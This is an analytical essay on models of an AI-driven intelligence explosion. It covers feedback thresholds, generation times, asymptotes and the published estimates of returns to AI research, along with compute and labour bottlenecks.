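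If the supply of chips keeps growing, feedback below the threshold can produce a steady doubling. Suppose the computing power available to AI researchers doubles every year and r is 0.8. Without feedback, A would double 0.8 times a year. With feedback, effort grows with both chips and A. If A doubles x times a year, effort doubles 1 + x times, so x = 0.8 · (1 + x), which gives x = 4. Feedback makes progress five times as fast, and the logarithmic plot eventually becomes a straight line again. In general, feedback multiplies the speed by 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1, and no steady rate exists when r is 1 or more.

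With a fixed stock of chips, by contrast, a steady doubling continues only if r is exactly 1. Forethought thinks this is unlikely to happen by chance, but suggests that people might keep progress close to a steady pace by tightening restrictions when it seemed too fast and relaxing them when it seemed too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones introduced a version of the standard model in which researchers get in one another's way, so doubling the number working at once less than doubles progress. If r still means the growth of software divided by the growth of effort, the threshold stays at 1 but the explosion is slower. Suppose r is 2 and doubling the workforce multiplies progress by only 1.41. Each doubling then takes 84 per cent as long as the last, and the asymptote comes after 44 months instead of 24.

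Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, like the number of people each infected person infects. It depends on how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, how much of that benefit remains after testing, training and deployment, and how quickly progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles if the number is above 1, but its effects die away if the number is below 1. In the standard model, where all of the benefit remains, the reproduction number equals r. If only half remained, r would have to be above 2 for an explosion.

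In Burtsev's model, a larger research budget speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so the speed of progress doesn't prove whether the number is above or below 1. The number can also be above 1 for an industry even if it is below 1 inside every company. Suppose an industry has two companies, and each improvement at either one leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at the other. The reproduction number is then 0.7 inside each company but 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 for the industry.

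### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

In the standard model, all growth that is faster than exponential has an asymptote. Ord shows that this is due to the assumption that growth depends on a power of A. Let f(A) be the amount by which A grows per month at each level. A small gain dA then takes dA/f(A) months, and the time needed to become infinite is the sum of all these small times:

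T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

If the sum is finite, the curve has an asymptote. The sum is finite when f(A) is proportional to A^1.5, as in the standard model with r equal to 2. When f(A) is proportional to A · log A, the sum is infinite, but growth is still faster than exponential because the relative growth rate keeps rising.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes seven months, the second 7/2, the third 7/3, the fourth 7/4 and so on. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the total time grows without limit. The third and fourth doublings together take more than 3.5 months, since each takes at least 7/4. The next four also take more than 3.5 months, and so do the next eight. Going from any number of doublings to twice that number takes at least 3.5 months, so A is finite at every date.

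This growth is fast even without an asymptote. A doubles 16 times in the first two years and 95 times in the first three, and 95 doublings would multiply it by about 4 × 10²⁸.

Growth proportional to A · log A follows nearly the same pattern. The equation was proposed by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns holds that technological progress speeds itself up. According to Ord, Kurzweil chose it because it avoids an asymptote, and he believed that long-run data already showed the double exponential growth it produces, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil is closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, but he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

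Kurzweil's law therefore describes growth that is faster than steady doubling but slower than hyperbolic growth. METR's seven-month doubling trend would not be an example of it, because the law predicts a line that curves upwards on a logarithmic plot, and METR's line is straight.

The equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of A, perhaps because they learned from one another. But Ord considers this a narrow possibility, since even a mild tendency for ideas to get harder to find could slow growth to below the rate the equation gives.

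The table compares these kinds of growth, again assuming a first doubling of seven months. Ten doublings make A about 1,000 times as large.

| Kind of growth | Doubling times in months | Time for ten doublings | Time to the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, r = 0.5 | 7, 14, 28, … | 597 years | none |
| AI research, r = 1 | 7, 7, 7, … | 70 months | none |
| Kurzweil's pattern, roughly | 7, 3.5, 2.3, … | 20.5 months | none |
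| AI research, r = 2 | 7, 4.9, 3.5, … | 23.2 months | 23.9 months |
| AI research, ideas never get harder | 7, 3.5, 1.75, … | 14 months | 14 months |

Kurzweil's pattern reaches 1,000 times the starting level almost three months before hyperbolic growth with r = 2 does. The hyperbolic curve's asymptote matters only at much higher levels, so it is a poor guide to how disruptive the growth would be.

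People can also easily mistake a rising growth rate for hyperbolic growth. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the curve never reaches an asymptote, as a hyperbola would.

A logarithmic scale can make explosive growth look steady, but it can't remove a vertical asymptote, because if A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm.

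### The time each loop takes

All these equations assume that every tiny improvement immediately speeds up work on the next. In practice, an improvement helps AI do research only once it is finished and in use. Ord calls the time for one full turn of the feedback loop the generation time. His example is the howl from a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel between them. People may not notice such short steps, and a continuous equation describes them well enough, but a loop in AI research may take months or years.

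Suppose every turn takes seven months, and each AI system builds a successor whose level, A, is the square of its own. Starting from 2, the levels are 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. These four turns contain one, two, four and eight doublings, so the average doubling time falls from seven months in the first turn to less than one in the fourth. After 28 months, A is still finite, because it has risen only four times, each time by a finite amount. If A instead grew continuously at a rate proportional to A², with the same first doubling time, it would become infinite after 14 months.

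For A to become infinite by a certain date, infinitely many turns must take place before it. No improvement per turn, however large, can make up for having too few turns. Ord proves that a curve made up of such steps has an asymptote exactly when two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total
- A grows without limit as the number of turns increases

The first condition is hard to meet. Generation times of 7, 3.5, 1.75 months and so on meet it, because they add up to 14 months. Generation times of 7, 7/2, 7/3 months and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit even though they approach zero. Generation times that stay above some minimum also fail, even if the minimum is one second. The second condition is easy to meet. Adding 1 to A on every turn is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on.

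The doubling time can't replace the generation time in this test, because it depends on both how long a turn takes and how much A grows in that turn. A one-second turn that doubles A and a two-second turn that quadruples it have the same doubling time. In the repeated-squaring example, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays constant.

Ord shows how sharp the rule is by comparing two extreme loops. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n as long as the first turn, and each turn multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 as long and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has an asymptote. But if both start with A at 1 and a turn of seven months, then after about 15 months A has more than 600 digits in the first loop and is about 3 in the second. The second loop would take nearly 59 years to reach its asymptote. The theorem is correct, but we can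 learn almost nothing about a curve's first few years from whether it has an asymptote.

In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, from 1985, generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. As Ord describes it, AI researchers design faster chips and then run on them. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months, so speed grows without limit as the four-year mark approaches. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that this can happen even if chips improve more slowly than exponentially. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the generation times still add up to a finite total, but if it is only n times as fast, they don't.

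Both models leave out the growing inputs behind Moore's law and the time it takes to produce a new kind of chip. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. On this view, an intelligence explosion would normally be faster than exponential but have no asymptote, which was only a narrow possibility in the continuous models. Growth is faster than exponential whenever the gain per turn rises more than in proportion to A.

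Burtsev reaches a similar limit by adding a fixed delay to the feedback. A small advantage can then grow by at most a factor of the reproduction number in each cycle, however large the research effort. If that number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the advantage can double no faster than every six months. Only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback would raise that limit.

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive an explosion, through improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. If software feedback alone is too weak, adding the other two might still push the whole system over the threshold for an explosion. But the software loop has the shortest delays, and the chip production loop has the longest because it requires new factories, so an explosion that needed all three would be slower than one driven by software alone.

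### Where the curves end

If the generation time has a minimum, an explosion can end in another steady doubling. Suppose each turn doubles A, the first turn takes seven months, and each later turn takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Without a minimum, A would become infinite after 70 months. If no turn can take less than one month, A starts doubling once a month after 19 turns, which take about 60 months. By month 70, it has doubled 28 times.

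Ord considers it quite plausible that an exponential driven by human research would give way to a period of faster-than-exponential growth, then to a much steeper exponential, and finally to a plateau. The plateau would come when A approached a ceiling, as on any S-curve.

If a feedback loop includes a training run that takes months, the loop takes at least that long. Efficiency gains could shorten the run, but Ord expects every loop to eventually reach a minimum length.

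Several things could put a ceiling on A itself. Neural networks may not make the best possible use of a given amount of computation, and silicon chips may not be the best possible hardware. Some skills may lack enough training data. A solar system with one star has a finite supply of energy, and even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and couldn't predict every chaotic process. Progress might also stop well before any of these limits if the first AI researchers had weaknesses they couldn't overcome.

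In the standard model, r falls as software approaches such a ceiling and reaches zero at the ceiling, where more research brings no further progress. An explosion therefore starts to slow when r drops below 1, which may happen some way below the ceiling.

A ceiling on capability would stop both steady doubling and hyperbolic growth, but at very different dates. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, a steady seven-month doubling would reach it in just under six years. Hyperbolic growth with r equal to 2 would reach it in less than two years, if r stayed at 2 throughout. Growth would then be within a month of its asymptote, so the ceiling would limit how far the explosion went but barely shorten it.

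Physical limits don't apply to every measure. METR's time horizon would be infinite for a system that never failed at the tasks it covers, but computing power per dollar and the number of AI researchers must stay finite.

Nobody knows how far the ceiling on software is above the first systems that could do all AI research. Forethought sees no reason to think it is close. Human intelligence evolved only far enough for people to do science, and the first such systems will probably need far more computation to train than a person's brain uses before adulthood, which suggests a lot of room for greater efficiency. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how quickly r would fall as software approached the ceiling. Burtsev adds that any ceiling may apply only to one research approach. A new kind of AI architecture could raise it and start another burst of growth, so a plateau might not be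 final.

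## How strongly AI research feeds back on itself

The threshold of r = 1 matters once AI does all the research, but researchers can estimate r from the work people have done so far. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every nine months and effort doubles every twelve, r is 12/9, or about 1.3. Published central estimates run from about 0.8 to 4, and most of the ranges around them include 1.

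### What past research suggests

Much of the later work starts from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They collected records of how quickly programs came to need less computation for the same performance.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, running the program (2012–2017) | 15 months |
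| Image recognition, training (2012–2019) | 16 months |
| Translation, training | 4 to 6 months |
| Go, training | 4 months |
| The video game Dota, training | 25 days |
| Language models, training (2012–2023) | 8 months |
| Language models, cost of running (since November 2021) | 3.6 months |

The two authors put most weight on language models, the most likely basis for AI systems that do research. The training record probably understates progress because it leaves out post-training. The record of running costs probably overstates progress because costs fell partly through cheaper chips and sellers accepting lower profits. The authors settled on a doubling time of about six months for both.

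They measured research effort by the number of researchers in each field. Most of their estimates of r come from work at Epoch AI by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who compared efficiency records with researcher numbers. The central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing programs learn from data, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. The lowest central estimate was 0.8, for chess programs.

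Forethought also estimated r for algorithms outside AI. Across many classes of algorithm, the median one became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. This gives an r of about 4. The estimate is fragile because nearly half of the classes hardly improved, and the median lies close to the edge of that group. A slightly different sample could have put r near zero. The number of programmers is also a rough measure of research effort, since most programmers don't do research on algorithms.

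These records cover only efficiency, mostly in training. The authors therefore raised their estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as fine-tuning and faster-running models, and by up to another factor of two for new capabilities. That gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because the supply of chips grew throughout the period and may have produced some of the progress they had attributed to researchers.

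The final range of 0.5 to 2 extends above and below the threshold of 1 by the same factor. The adjustments are also mostly judgement, and each is a factor of about two, which is enough to change whether most of the measured values imply an explosion or a fizzle.

Later estimates of r are still near the threshold of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several. A second Forethought study, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, gives a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, put r at 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. Of these ranges, only the one for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The lowest estimate, for chess, has a 95% range of 0.53 to 1.12, which still doesn't rule out an explosion. Tadepalli lists Eth and Davidson's estimate as 1 to 4, but their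 range for a fixed stock of chips is 0.5 to 2.

### How strong the loop is today

Even if r is above 1, software won't take off by itself while people do most of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated the strength of the loop as it stands, with AI doing part of the work. They multiplied three quantities:

strength = r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency)

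If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when nobody adds people or chips.

They used a value of 1 for r. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency, the number of staff at the leading companies, and the amount of computation for experiments each triple every year.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across models, each doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, which they put at 15 per cent more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

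They then made a rough estimate of the actual gain. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with Anthropic's coding agent, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and in a survey from spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which makes the strength of the loop 0.56. Each doubling of efficiency then raises research effort by 48 per cent, but sustaining an acceleration would require 100 per cent. The paper concludes that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

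The 9 per cent could easily be too high. People tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and the paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely an overestimate. That figure also refers to the productivity of engineers, while research needs computation as well as labour.

But 9 per cent is an average, so it doesn't show whether the return has changed recently. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points made research only 1.2 times as productive and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the later points would then have added about 15 per cent, and the loop would already be almost at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

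Naam went further in September 2026, claiming that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The same formula gives a gap of that size if labour is counted as only part of research. Epoch AI has estimated that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With labour weighted at one third, engineers who are four times as productive raise total research effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6 times. Over 16 points, that is 2.9 per cent per point, which puts the strength of the loop at 0.19, so it would have to be 5.3 times stronger. If engineers are only twice as productive, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, effort rises 1.26 times and the loop would have to be almost 11 times stronger.

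The table shows the strength of the loop for these cases. The last column uses tenfold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency instead of threefold. The tenfold figure is a 2026 Epoch AI estimate that covers all stages of training.

| Growth in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength if efficiency triples each year | Strength if efficiency grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
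| 2 times | 4.4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.6 times | 2.9% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 1.26 times | 1.5% | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The loop already sustains itself in one of the eight cases. That case combines the most generous survey result with fast algorithmic progress, so it is probably not the true one, but nobody has the data to rule it out. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published the following month, Naam described the gap of 5 to 10 times as a tentative calibration, which is fair. A weak loop today is also only limited evidence about a future in which AI does all the research, because the loop's strength would then depend on r alone.

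### Loops that run through the economy

All these calculations leave out what companies do with the money that better AI earns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an April 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, takes this into account. It models an economy with several fields of research, including AI, in which progress in one field speeds up research in others.

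Cunningham and colleagues apply the paper's main result to AI. The result uses a square table, or matrix, of the strengths of every link. Each entry shows how much faster one input grows when there is 1 per cent more of another. The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures how much a gain multiplies as it passes through the whole network. If it is above 1, growth accelerates by itself.

For example, suppose 1 per cent better software speeds up software progress by 0.8 per cent and chip production by 0.4 per cent, while 1 per cent more chips speed them up by 0.7 and 0.5 per cent. Growth in software alone would slow, since 0.8 is below 1, and so would growth in chip production alone, at 0.5. Growth in the combined system would accelerate, because the matrix of these four effects has a largest eigenvalue of 1.2, which is above 1.

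The same reasoning applies to a single company, whose better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. This is already happening. Cunningham and colleagues left this effect out of their estimate because it works more slowly and would require five more quantities, such as how much output rises with AI capability. Their 0.56 therefore measures only the strength of the software loop, without any help from investment.

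### Cheaper models and smarter models

Most of these estimates treat AI's research output as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI improves separately in capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all) and efficiency (how much work a given amount of computation does on those tasks). Doing the same task better counts as a gain in efficiency, because the model treats one outstanding piece of work as equivalent to several adequate ones.

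An explosion requires models both to become cheaper to run and to learn new tasks. If they only became cheaper to run, AI would do its share of the tasks at almost no cost, but the tasks left to people would limit the pace of research. If they only learned new tasks, the same chips would have to spread the same amount of AI labour over more work. Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether growth accelerates.

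Tadepalli estimates that the work AI can do with a given amount of computation grows 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows 2.4-fold. The usual calculation then gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. In METR's suite, tasks become rarer at a steady rate as they get longer, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Only 46 per cent of the horizon's growth counts, because the rest came from more training compute.

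The next step is to convert the share of automated tasks into research output. Even with unlimited AI labour, output can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises this limit about sixfold. The return to capability is the number of times the limit doubles for each doubling of research effort, and it comes to 3.45.

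Tadepalli then drew each uncertain input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times.

| | Central value | 95% range | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Return to capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

On this estimate, smarter models yield roughly three times the return of cheaper ones, but the extra return doesn't help if efficiency is too low. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of draws, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability, because the ranges only reflect weak and conflicting published estimates.

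The estimated return to capability is probably too high. METR chose its tasks to test models and included few very long ones, so the task lengths are a poor guide to how researchers spend their time. If long tasks made up more of real research than of METR's set, each doubling of the horizon would automate less of that research. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, a doubling automates only 30 per cent of the remaining work, and the estimated return falls to about 1.4.

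The assumption of a sharp cut-off doesn't hold even on METR's own tasks, and in real research the result depends on the success rate chosen. In OpenAI's records, the 80% horizon doubled only about every year and a half. At that rate, the return to capability would be about 0.8, which could be low enough to prevent an explosion.

The model also leaves out two things that could make an explosion more likely. It assumes that some tasks always remain for people, so it can't describe fully automated research. It also counts AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task, though forecasters who expect an explosion often give such judgement a large role. The model also leaves out Ord's generation times, which could make an explosion less likely. Without them, its growth has a vertical asymptote whenever both returns are above 1.

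### Why the estimates disagree

The rate of efficiency progress matters most in Tadepalli's simulation. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. When the runs are ranked by efficiency progress, none of the slowest fifth led to an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did.

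The estimate of 2.5-fold yearly growth pools four sources that differ widely. The falling price of open models that reach the same score on graduate-level science questions implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. Studies of language model training and of image recognition give 2.7-fold and 2.5-fold, respectively. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. This implies growth of only about 1.09-fold a year from improvements that work at any scale. Dividing each source's growth rate by the growth rate of staff gives returns of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10, respectively.

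If the lowest value is the right one to use, it would rule out a software explosion. With a fixed stock of chips, methods that help only in ever larger training runs would stop producing gains. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected more computation each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for other methods, though past data can't show how successful they would be.

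Research effort is just as hard to measure. Staff and computing power have both grown exponentially, so either could explain a steady rise in efficiency, and we can't separate their effects using the historical record. The table shows how r changes with the measure of effort. The number of staff grows 2.4-fold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort means staff | r if effort means computing power |
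|---|---|---|
| 1.09×, methods that work at any scale | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10× | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Under the most common estimate of efficiency growth, whether r is above 1 depends on whether research effort is measured in people or chips. The ideal measure would weight each input by its share of spending, but AI companies don't publish those shares. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computation used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If that counts as research effort, effort has been growing faster than staff numbers, and r is lower.

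The data also cover short and mismatched periods. The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, the staff figures start with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the often-cited threefold growth in efficiency describes the years up to 2023. If efficiency and effort both grow at constant rates, even a longer record would not show whether effort caused the progress, because each additional year would only confirm the same ratio. To find out, researchers would need periods in which effort sped up or slowed down by itself.

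The estimates also depend on what counts as capability. Forethought adjusted for this with a rough factor of two, Cunningham and colleagues used a benchmark index, and Tadepalli used task lengths. Changing the index's units wouldn't affect the strength of the loop, because a change that raises one factor in the formula lowers another. But the index has to track the skills that matter for research. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will get much better at improving algorithms, where tests are quick and clear, without improving as much at other work. The loop could then be above the threshold for a narrow set of skills but have little effect on the wider economy.

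### The general case from diminishing returns

Some critics reject an intelligence explosion without estimating r. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that self-improving systems such as science already exist and don't explode. Scientists have better tools and far more colleagues than a century ago, but he says progress has been roughly linear because each advance takes more effort than the last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad likewise argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that bottlenecks and physical limits would stop the rapid growth an explosion requires.

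The usual reply is that diminishing returns still allow an explosion as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, that is, when r is above 1. The forum discussion *the ai explosion might never happen* also includes this reply.

The chip industry, often cited as an example of ideas getting harder to find, supports this reply. Between the early 1970s and 2014, its number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. That implies an r of about 5, and Forethought reports estimates of 5 to 7 for computing hardware. The industry didn't explode because the research still needed people.

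Chollet's comparison with science has the same weakness. Past science relied on people, whose number didn't double each time their methods improved. His argument is more convincing as a warning that AI research may contain steps that more intelligence can't speed up.

A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, models diminishing returns in machine design with an equation in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Its author expects these returns to diminish as they do in chess. Under this equation, intelligence after a time T is roughly proportional to T · log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line. The post concludes that people who predict an explosion have to show why machine design should be different from chess.

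This result depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If chess programs' Elo scores, which are logarithms of playing strength, rose in proportion to T · log T, the scores would grow almost linearly, but playing strength would grow faster than exponentially because its growth rate would keep rising with log T. The equation is therefore no evidence against an explosion until someone specifies what is growing and how much it contributes to research.

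Naam offers more direct evidence, from experiments in which many AI agents work on a problem together. Adding agents helped them finish sooner but helped much less with solving harder problems. The gains often grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents, or levelled off. If research as a whole had such returns, running more copies of an AI system would add too little effort to keep progress accelerating, at any fixed value of r. Models of an explosion assume far better returns. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, for example, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

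A figure of 2.6 needs strong evidence, because it means that each researcher becomes more productive as their number grows, while the usual worry is that researchers duplicate one another's work. But Naam's experiments probably understate what more agents could do. A research field has many problems that separate teams can work on at once, and Naam accepts that output can rise in proportion to the number of workers when jobs are independent. Each round of the feedback loop could also produce better models, not only more copies.

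OpenAI's own data suggest that research output grows much more slowly than AI use. Naam points out that, per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship continued, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of research, though, because better analysis could make each one more informative.

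A common reply to Thorstad's point about physical limits is that the limits are very far away. Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude, or about 66 to 100 doublings, before reaching them. That estimate includes gains from better chips and more of them, so software alone has less room to improve, and r could fall below 1 long before the limits are reached.

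In 2013, when neither side had measurements, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the intelligence explosion, suggested settling the argument by having people write down their assumed returns on research as formal curves. Others could then check which curves were already inconsistent with the historical record. He made the proposal in *New report*, which announced his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The estimates of r are an attempt at this check, but they have ruled out very few of the curves, mainly because there is no historical case in which research effort changed while everything else stayed the same.

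### Measuring the loop by experiment

AI companies could create such cases. Whitfill called for experiments in an Epoch AI article he wrote with Ho, and a paper by Cunningham, Whitfill and others describes a design. A company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and of computing power for experiments, then compare their progress. Because the amounts would be random, a general rise in computing power couldn't explain faster progress in the better-staffed teams.

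The comparison would show how far labour can replace computation. If doubling the researchers made a team almost twice as fast, many AI systems working as researchers could speed up progress even on a fixed stock of chips. If teams sped up only with both more researchers and more computation, AI labour alone would add little.

Such a trial would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams different amounts of AI labour instead of moving people around, which would also be closer to the case that matters, where AI does the research. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but from people who make decisions about staff and computation.

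A short trial would measure only part of r. It would show how much more progress comes from more effort today, but r also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and a few months of work would hardly make them harder to find. Researchers could estimate that rate by having some teams improve an older set of training methods and others the current set, then comparing how much work each further gain takes. This would work only if the teams, human or AI, didn't already know how the older methods were later improved, which might be hard to arrange.

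Another randomised trial could measure how much a more capable model adds to research, which is the least certain number in Cunningham and colleagues' formula. Some teams would use an older model and others a newer one. With models one point apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the trial would have to detect a gain of about 15 per cent, which differences between teams could easily hide. With models five points apart, the newer one would make research effort about 2.2 times as productive if the loop were at the threshold, but only about 1.5 times as productive under the paper's estimate of 9 per cent per point. Even a fairly small trial could distinguish between those two gains.

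## What could slow or stop the feedback

The estimates of r assume that AI researchers never run short of anything else they need. On that assumption, GovAI calculates that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But research also takes data, computing power for experiments, and time to train each new model, and people may still have to do part of the work.

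For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Participants raised computing power as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. The paper doesn't list training time among the constraints. The interviews were open conversations with a small, non-random sample, so the counts show which constraints came to mind but are weak evidence of how serious each one is.

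### Computation for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Suppose each experiment needs one researcher and 100 chips for a week, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. A company with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips runs 1,000 experiments a week. If it adds a million AI researchers, it still runs 1,000 experiments a week, because every chip is already busy. (This ignores the chips that the AI researchers themselves run on.)

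Labour and computation are strict complements in this example. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is zero for strict complements and measures how far real research departs from that case. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computation, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more computation per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics for the research effort F that a company gets from computation K and labour L:

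F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of computation. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when labour increases and computation stays fixed, assuming each has a weight of one half. Two of the σ values are estimates from the paper.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
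| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.893 | 2.9 | 16 | about 325 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.583 | 4.6 | about 330 | no limit |

When σ is above 1, a software explosion requires only that r be above 1, as in the standard model. When σ is exactly 1, extra labour counts in proportion to its weight, so r must be above 2 if that weight is one half. When σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because it would mean that a fixed team of people could cause an explosion.

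One estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compares the computation each company used per employee with the relative price of labour and computation. The resulting σ of 2.58 would make the two good substitutes.

They then tried a second version, in which research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models. To measure how many such experiments a company can run, they divided its research computation by its training computation. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and frontier experiments strict complements.

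The two versions reach opposite conclusions because one uses the price of a calculation and the other uses the price of an experiment at the frontier. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need 1,000 times as much of it. A calculation then costs a tenth as much, but a frontier experiment costs 100 times as much. Over the period, AI companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computation. If computation was getting cheaper, they were apparently using it to replace labour. If experiments were getting more expensive and took up a larger share of spending anyway, the companies apparently couldn't do without them.

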